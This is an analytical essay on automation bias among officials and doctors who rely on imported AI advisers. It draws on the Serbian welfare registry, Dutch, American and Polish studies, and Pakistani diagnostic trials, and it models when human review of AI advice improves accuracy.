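# Automation Bias in Governments That Cannot Audit Imported AI Advisers

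## What automation bias is, and what checking an AI adviser takes

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, so that its errors pass unchecked. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. It has since become a problem for governments, because ministries with few technical staff now take advice from systems designed, funded or run from abroad. Some use a formula to rank poor households, and others are chatbots that draft policy.

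Jelena, a single mother in Belgrade on social assistance, worked four days over August and September and earned 6,000 dinars, about 51 euros. The Social Card registry, which gathers data on benefit recipients from other state databases, showed 150,000 dinars, a figure from the tax office. Jelena brought the welfare office proof from the state body that records insured earnings, but the office stopped her assistance anyway. She told Amnesty International (2023) that the staff said they "can't do anything, it's the computer that says it".

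Several things may explain why nobody corrected the figure. Some Serbian social workers told Amnesty International that the software gave them no way to override a notification. Others feared punishment, since the ministry could now watch what every office did. Staff also often deferred to data they had already found to be wrong. The researchers attributed this partly to automation bias and partly to the locked records. The Ministry of Labour replied that the registry only flags discrepancies, that social workers make the decisions, and that they did not need to know how the system works to do their job.

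Only one of these explanations is automation bias. A caseworker who knows the figure is false but signs out of fear is not biased towards the machine, yet the file looks the same as if they had trusted it.

### The terms

An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Deference means accepting the advice without checking it, which may or may not be a mistake. The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that officials change.

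State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, and the parts that matter here are mainly staff, data and technical skill. An imported AI adviser is a system that recommends decisions or drafts policy and is designed, financed or hosted outside the state that uses it. The Serbian registry qualifies because the World Bank funded it in 2021 as part of a larger loan of 82.6 million euros, according to Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation*. It is closer to a database with alerts than to a modern AI model, but a caseworker using it faces the same choice.

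### The early experiments

The laboratory work on automation bias came out of aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a NASA project with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes five studies. In the first, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended the response. The aid was right on 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

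Students using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Their score was almost exactly the aid's own, so the students added almost nothing to its performance.

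Too much trust does not explain this. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94% both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions. How much people rely on an aid can differ from how much they trust it, which is why Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling.

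Skitka then tried remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen did not help. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The last three studies used written scenarios that put the machine's reading and the gauge's reading side by side and stated how reliable each was. Participants then no longer preferred the machine. People apparently fail to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and then discounting it.

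Students working for course credit are very different from caseworkers, but a parallel simulator study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the International AI Safety Report that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its strength depends on the task, the interface and accountability.

### When deferring is the right thing to do

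The aided students beat the unaided ones despite their errors, so it is not obvious how much checking an official should do. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, recommends barring humans from interfering in tasks where the machine is clearly better, because their corrections make the results worse. A small model shows when human corrections have this effect.

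Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a household qualifies for aid. The tool is right with probability p. An official reviews each answer, catches a wrong one with probability d, and wrongly rejects a right one with probability f. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one. After review, the share of correct decisions is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d.

Full deference gives p. Review does better only if the errors it repairs, (1 − p)d, outnumber the right answers it spoils, pf. Rearranged, that condition is

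p < d / (d + f).

Now give two officials the same tool, right 80% of the time, and 1,000 cases. The values of d and f are illustrative.

| | Expert (d = 0.6, f = 0.05) | Non-expert (d = 0.3, f = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled, of 800 | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong answers repaired, of 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Correct after review, of 1,000 | 880 | 740 |
| Override rate | 16% | 18% |
| Review pays if the tool's accuracy is below | about 92% | about 67% |

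The expert raises accuracy from 80% to 88%, while the non-expert lowers it to 74% and would have served the applicants better by accepting every recommendation. Their override rates are nearly the same, so a ministry that tracked only how often its staff disagree with the AI could not tell the useful reviewer from the harmful one.

The share of errors caught is also a poor measure on its own, because an official who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats checking as signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how well people tell a signal from noise. Its measure of sensitivity converts the rates d and f with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then subtracts the second result from the first. On that scale the expert scores about 1.9 and the non-expert about 0.5, where zero means rejecting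 at random.

In real work, d varies a great deal. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers to hard questions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, and people who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Reviewers of court default judgments did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses from bad advice.

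The model also helps separate automation bias from sensible deference. Suppose the official checks only a share c of the cases and accepts the AI's advice on the rest without checking. Accuracy becomes p + c[(1 − p)d − pf]. If the bracketed term is positive, skipping checks lowers accuracy, and an official who skips them because a machine has already answered is showing automation bias. If it is negative, skipping checks is the better policy. Carelessness also lowers c, and ruling it out requires a comparison group doing the same work without the machine, as in Skitka's study.

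*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. It classes deferring to an accurate system on everything as mere compliance, even if results improve. That seems right as a description of skill, but an official who cannot tell right advice from wrong must still decide cases, and compliance may be the best policy available.

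The threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the tool refuses aid to a household, and wrongly refusing a poor family does three times the harm of paying a family that is not poor. Then review is worth doing when p, now the share of refusals that are correct, is below 3d / (3d + f). For the non-expert, this raises the threshold from 67% to about 86%. A government that cares more about wrongly refused families than about wasted money should want even weak reviewers to check refusals.

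All of this assumes that somebody knows p. A vendor or lender may report 95% accuracy from tests in another country, while the tool reaches only 75% on local households with local records. An expert who believes the 95% figure stops reviewing, and accuracy stays at 75% when review would have raised it to about 86%. A non-expert still does better to defer at 75%, because review would lower accuracy to about 71%, and even at 60% it would add only three points. So untrained officials may be right to defer while the ministry gets a quarter of its decisions wrong and nobody there can tell. Telling these officials to be more vigilant won't fix that.

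"Expert" here means someone who knows the case, whether or not they understand the software. A Serbian social worker told Amnesty International that, before the registry was introduced, social workers knew that several cars registered to a very poor Roma family had probably been scrapped long ago. Someone with that knowledge may have a high d without being able to explain a line of the code.

### Three levels of audit

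An audit tests an adviser's outputs against the truth. It can cover one case, the whole system, or the goal the system was given, and a state may be able to do one of these audits but not another.

Auditing a single case takes a caseworker with time, evidence from outside the system, and the authority to change the answer. One Serbian social worker described a person whom the registry had flagged for living alone in a three-room house, though two of the rooms had no roof. A visit can reveal this without any statistical expertise, but social workers said the new system had made visits a lower priority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The person must be able to change the outcome, know when to change it, and have the discipline and motives to do so.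 Jelena's caseworkers had the knowledge they needed from her papers but said they lacked the power to act on it.

The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Awareness helped Skitka's students only with commission errors, in which people follow a system's wrong advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a system should not harm an overseer's career, and in Serbia this protection may have been more pressing than awareness.

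Auditing the whole system means estimating how often the tool fails. An auditor draws a sample of decisions, establishes the correct answer for each without relying on the tool, and counts the errors. This requires someone who can design a sample, and either money for fieldwork or records of what happened afterwards. The only access to the system the auditor needs is to its outputs, but finding out why it fails usually requires access to the model and its data as well.

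Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a woman who has reported abuse will be abused again. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, reports that police accept the score about 95% of the time. An override rate of 5% could mean blind trust or an excellent tool, but the Interior Ministry also tracks later harm. About 8% of the women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm. These figures are not p, because a score is not a yes/no answer and police protection changes the outcome it predicts, but they give critics and officials evidence to debate. Serbia's ministry, by contrast, told Amnesty International that it had documented no mistakes in the source data and that the income data were "100% accurate", which leaves it with no estimate of error.

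System audits often stop for lack of access. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that the auditing group offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018. Nothing came of the offers, and in 2021 the group began reverse-engineering the system from outside. Access was also a problem with the algorithm Poland used to sort unemployed people. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, observes that because access is restricted, it is often unknown whether such models were sound or their data reliable.

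A system can pass that test and still pursue the wrong goal. The Serbian registry flags a household at once when its income rises, and the household may lose its benefit. When the income falls again, the payments do not restart automatically, and the family has to reapply after three months. Poor families would still drop out of the programme even if every figure in the database were correct. To audit the goal, a government needs people who understand the policy and the law, evidence of who is harmed, access to the specification or contract, and enough bargaining power to change it.

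Poland managed this in court. Between 2014 and 2019, its job centres scored unemployed people and sorted them into three profiles, which decided what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), campaigners persuaded the human rights commissioner to challenge the scheme, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind it was unconstitutional, and the government ended the scheme a year later.

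### Formulas that rank the poor

Several of the systems in the cases below descend from the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roof material or ownership of a radio. Governments use it where most people have no payslips. Surveyors measure the consumption of a sample of households in detail, and a statistical procedure finds the weights on each trait that best predict consumption. Officials then apply those weights to everyone else and pay the households whose estimates fall below a cut-off. An exclusion error is a poor household classed as not poor, and an inclusion error is the reverse. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between them. If 30% of applicants are poor, a formula that rejects everyone is 70% accurate but excludes every poor household. The method also tends to overestimate the income of the very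 poorest, for a reason explained in the Kenyan case.

### Three claims to test

The first claim is that officials over-rely on AI advisers, accepting advice that their own checks would have improved. Direct evidence from government is limited. Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and were surprised how few dealt with automation bias. In Polish job centres, many clerks let the computer make the final decision, while others weighed its profile of the applicant with everything else they knew, and some adjusted the profile to suit the applicant.

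The second is that missing expertise makes over-reliance worse. The model supports this only in part, since a weak reviewer may lose nothing by deferring. Zerilli and colleagues also report that automation bias affects experts as much as novices. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), one of the weak teams relied on AI too much and one of the strong teams too little. But skill at the questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and middling teams best balanced relying on it too much against relying on it too little.

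The third is that foreign origin makes it worse. This is plausible because tests run elsewhere are weak evidence of local accuracy, a contract may prevent the government from examining the model, and a lender's backing may discourage officials from questioning it. The cases so far do not settle the question. The World Bank funded Serbia's registry, but the false income figure came from Serbia's own tax office, and the ministry that kept Eticas out was auditing its own system.

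## Experiments on Dutch civil servants and American cadets

Most experiments on automation bias have tested pilots, doctors or students, and few have tested officials. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with ordinary citizens and one with civil servants.

### The teacher-evaluation task

Each participant acted as a board member of a fictional secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial, and had to choose one to let go. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so a citizen could face this decision in real life. For each teacher, a table gave a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants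 had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The scores always conflicted with the written assessments. The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the one with the 4 never had the worst written assessment, and in some versions she had the best. A participant who let her go was therefore following the score against the other evidence. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record.

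| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates, 11.1% and 10.5% with both samples combined. Chance could easily explain this gap, although the data can't rule out a real difference of about four points. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

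Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write in their abstract that study 3 ended up "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias". Those findings were that citizens had not shown the bias, and the civil servants in study 3 leaned toward the opposite of it. A quick reader could mistake the quoted phrase for a claim that the civil servants showed the bias.

What these results show about real offices depends on what the task measured. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. This comparison would not detect over-reliance on the algorithm if people over-trusted human experts equally. The teachers were fictional, so there was no right answer and no way to count errors. If anything, most participants seem to have given the score too little weight. They read that it was 95% accurate and had no accuracy figure for the personnel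 officer, yet 77% to 89% of those who saw the algorithm's score dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

The layout of the task probably matters too. The Dutch participants saw all the evidence in one small table, much as Skitka's participants did in the written scenarios, where they no longer preferred the machine. The studies are therefore good evidence that officials will weigh contrary information they can already see, but the studies can't show whether a busy caseworker would look for it.

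Alon-Barkat and Busuioc explain the result differently. Pilots and clinicians have worked with reliable machines for years, whereas only 21% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score knew that public bodies used algorithms at all. Officials might defer more as they get used to such tools, but a single decision in an online survey can't show whether they do.

### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

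The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In half the cases the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and in the other half she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. Her score and assessment did not depend on her name. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent.

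| Share who let the low-scoring teacher go | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among citizens, the same low score hurt a teacher more if the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhere selectively to human and algorithmic advice alike, and that switching to an algorithm does not remove the problem. The evidence that this applies to algorithms is thin. The overall gap was about 47 people against 35, which is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction in advance (p = 0.042, or 0.083 without that assumption). Nearly all of the gap comes from people who saw the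 consultants' scores, while the algorithm's scores produced a gap of one point. The difference between the two sources could also be due to chance, so it is unclear from this study whether algorithms are better or worse in this respect.

Some supporting evidence from outside the laboratory comes from courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made judges consult a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

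The civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were less likely to let the teacher go if she had a Moroccan name. They took the survey between 2 and 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that included nationality among its criteria to pick out benefit claims for closer inspection. Officials checked the flagged claims by hand. They wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke apart.

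Human review did not protect these families. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations had discriminated. This is a problem for any government that relies on staff to catch a machine's mistakes. If officials share the suspicion built into a tool, they are least likely to catch its errors about the people it treats worst, and a good average record of catching errors can hide this failure.

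Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. A third of the sample named it when giving an example of a government algorithm. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm 6.9% of the time and the consultants 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the explanation, though any difference is harder to detect in a smaller group.

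The civil servants may also have given the answer they thought respectable, since a panel with links to the government had invited them, and the name El Amrani made the purpose of the task fairly easy to guess. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training explains the result, because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. No civil servants took the test before the scandal, so nobody can compare results from before and after it. If the scandal was the cause, officials can learn from a public failure to distrust a tool, but it is unclear how long the lesson lasts.

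### How reliance changes with knowledge of AI

The Dutch studies asked participants whether they knew that public bodies used AI, but did not otherwise measure their understanding of it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this understanding in 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being in training.

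Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining what they had heard about AI, their experience with it and their answers to two quiz questions. People with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure over-rely on it, and the well informed find a balance between the two. Bengio and colleagues cite the study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

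The data support the left side of this curve better than the right. The fitted curve peaks at a background score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. For most people in the sample, then, knowing more about AI went with changing their answer more often. The 16% at the top appears to be the curve's value at a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone achieved, the curve is at about 19%, close to where it started. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

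The main results also count switching to correct advice the same as switching to wrong advice, so they don't measure errors. An appendix gives a better measure for the people who did badly in the practice rounds, counting only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people with little AI background, about half of these switches were improvements, which is no better than chance. The share rose to nearly 70% among people with more background.

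Skill at the task itself also mattered. People who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all five. Someone who can't identify the aircraft has little reason to stick with a first guess, so some of this extra reliance is probably sensible.

This suggests that a short course on AI could make staff in a ministry with few specialists use it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. That is only a possibility, because the study measured the background people already had and did not train anyone.

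### The West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets knew more about AI on every measure and were more cautious about it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the comparison group leaned clearly towards agreeing.

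Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and a comparison group from the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also calculated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for AI background, practice score, age and sex, and found 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

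They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Refusing good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their own system's correct identification of it as civilian. But the 45% figure is probably too high. The number of trials behind it is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Only a changed answer counted as following advice, so a cadet who was right from the start and then received correct advice would count as having rejected it.

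Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation for the cadets' lower error rate, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets take compulsory courses on military technology and expect to depend on such systems in combat. But they were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the comparison group managed 52%, about what guessing would give. The adjusted figures take practice scores into account, though five quick rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two groups also answered in different years, 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets were mostly American men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 57% women.

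The experiment tested only errors of commission. Participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had spoken, so nobody could make an error of omission. The results therefore do not cover cases in which a welfare office overlooks a family in need because its registry failed to flag them.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The label made little difference in the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues treat this result as a sign of well-judged trust, and it is generally sensible to trust a well-tested system more. In this experiment, however, the label was no guide to accuracy, because the experimenters made both advisers wrong equally often. An official who relies on a foreign vendor's test results is in much the same position.

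Both aircraft studies are consistent with the idea that limited expertise worsens over-reliance, but they involve two kinds of expertise. Knowledge of the task made people less likely to change their answers. Knowledge of AI had a more complicated effect, and a little may be worse than none. Neither study tested people who knew the work well but knew nothing about AI, which may be true of many experienced social workers.

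### Override rates in the field

In these experiments it costs nothing to disagree with the machine. In a government office it can cost time and invite trouble.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials who used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Their use varied with whether they understood the tool, saw value in it or had a chance to modify it. Interviews are a weak test of automation bias, though, because people can't report errors they never noticed.

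In Polish job centres, software assigned people a profile based on their answers to 24 questions, and the counsellor could change it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), gives a later estimate of below 4%. With either figure, it looks as if counsellors deferred to the software, particularly as the third profile excluded people from most of the help on offer.

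Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. They had reasons not to do it often. Every change required a written justification, and a message in the software reminded counsellors that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could inspect. They were also short of time, with 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014 and an average profiling interview of 5.2 minutes that December. The Polish digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. In one office it studied, staff saw 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each.

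Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. They asked the questions aloud, hid the list of possible answers on the ministry's advice, and decided which box best matched what the person had said. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" for a homeless person whose real problem was having no address to give employers. Counsellors sometimes made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Some of this judgment never appeared as an override, so the official figure understates how much staff shaped the outcome.

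Not every override was a correction. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed to contradict their answers. A higher override rate might have meant that more officials were acting on suspicion, which would not have helped the people they misjudged.

The rate of 0.58% is consistent with very different situations. The software might make a mistake about once in 170 cases, with counsellors catching every one. Or it might be wrong in one case out of five, with able counsellors, who override 16% of the cases they examine, examining fewer than 4% of all cases.

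Poland had no known right answers that could be used to tell these situations apart. The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs, but the ministry did not measure those needs when it built the formula. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry adjusted the scoring until about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, and later changed the target to 15–70–15. In practice the shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG. A counsellor who accepted a profile may have had no better information about the person's needs. The unemployed had no right of appeal, though appeals might have revealed mistakes, and Fundacja Panoptykon recommended giving them that right.

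None of the experiments above involved officials in a low- or lower-middle-income country, and no such experiment seems to have been published. The Netherlands and the United States can call on many more specialists than the governments that most often import AI advisers. The closest evidence comes from Pakistan, where researchers gave trained doctors wrong AI advice.

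## Two trials of doctors in Pakistan given wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. The researchers inserted mistakes into the advice that half of the doctors received. Pakistan is short of medical specialists and its doctors have heavy patient loads, so their position somewhat resembles that of officials who take advice from a foreign system and have few experts to consult.

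### The 2025 trial

All 44 doctors held a medical degree and were on Pakistan's medical register. They had also completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to each group and gave everyone 75 minutes. For each case, doctors could read or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation, and could also use conventional medical resources.

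The control group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other group received the same kind of advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers wanted subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, sets out the scoring rules. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed, so someone who chose the wrong disease could still earn a fair number of points. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained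 Physicians*.

| | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they include cases where the advice was correct. If doctors in the second group did as well as the control group on the three cases with correct advice, they scored about 28 points lower on each of the other three. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. If the errors did not affect the other 30%, the loss among those who consulted it was nearer 40 points on each flawed case. Both figures would be too high if the errors also made doctors suspicious of the correct advice,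 since some of the loss would then have occurred on the cases where the advice was correct.

The doctors had about twelve minutes per case, could check other sources and faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI, yet many still followed its wrong advice. Their 20 hours of training did not prevent this. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training reduced the damage.

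The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so they may be easier or harder to spot than a language model's own mistakes. The errors appeared in half of the cases, which gave an attentive doctor several chances to become wary. Doctors might be less alert with a tool that fails once in twenty cases, though the trial didn't test this.

### The cost of bad advice and the value of a tool

The control group received correct advice rather than none, so the 28-point gap is the difference between getting correct and wrong advice. Part of the gap is help that the group given wrong advice missed, and the rest is harm, meaning that those doctors did worse than they would have done alone. A doctor who would have misdiagnosed the patient anyway missed out on help, but the wrong advice did not cause the mistake.

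Let g be the points that correct advice adds to a doctor's unaided score on a case, and h the points that wrong advice takes away. The trial estimates g + h at about 28. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, its average value per case is

(1 − e)g − eh,

which is positive when e < g / (g + h). If g is 20 and h is 8, the tool is worth having unless it is wrong more than 71% of the time. If g is 5 and h is 23, it does harm once it is wrong more than 18% of the time. The trial's results fit both of these cases equally well, and a ministry deciding whether to adopt a tool would need to know which one it was in.

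The same team had already run a trial comparing doctors with and without the tool. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 Pakistani doctors, all trained in using AI, who worked through up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Those who could consult GPT-4o in addition to conventional resources scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

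The figure of 27.5 is not a reliable value for g. Using it would make h almost zero, which would mean wrong advice was nearly harmless compared with no advice. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered the same scoring rules for this trial, but the doctors were different, and the 27.5 points are an average over cases GPT-4o got right and cases it got wrong. The doctors with GPT-4o also scored 13.5 points lower than the control group in the wrong-advice trial, so that trial's cases may have been easier or its ready-made recommendations more useful. The value of g also varies between settings. In the United States, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain from giving doctors GPT-4.

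Still, the doctors who received wrong advice on half of their cases scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% their colleagues scored without AI. They were quite possibly better off with the sabotaged tool than with none.

In the earlier trial, doctors also relied too little on the AI. GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors using it by 11.5 points, so on average they would have done better by copying its answers. Yet doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. The computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases and defer to the AI on the rest would have outscored both the AI and the other doctors.

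The earlier trial compared doctors with and without access to the tool, and all of them had been trained to evaluate AI output. It therefore didn't test LUMS's conclusion that such training is essential, though the conclusion may be true.

### When doctors commit to an answer first

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of skin disease, provides the missing baseline. In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

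In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of them, so they were not deferring blindly. They gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more favourably. Even so, the result is a warning for offices that treat a list of sources as a safeguard, because a passage about the right disease can seem to prove an answer when it does not.

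When doctors see the AI's advice may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a research summary from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Chanda's physicians had to commit to a view before seeing the recommendation, while the doctors in Lahore could read it whenever they liked.

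Experience helps too, at least in radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. With correct suggestions, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. With wrong suggestions, the shares fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Because the two groups performed almost equally with good advice, an office could lose its experienced staff and see little change in its results until the tool made a mistake. The experiment supports the claim that missing expertise makes over-reliance worse, though even the most experienced readers did badly with wrong suggestions. Zerilli, by contrast, found that experts are just as prone to automation bias.

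Results in real clinics have been rather different. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial at 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most care. Fifty-two officers, chosen at random, got a language model inside their patient-records software, and 51 did not. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and facilities, the estimate favoured the AI, but the data are also consistent with it making no difference.

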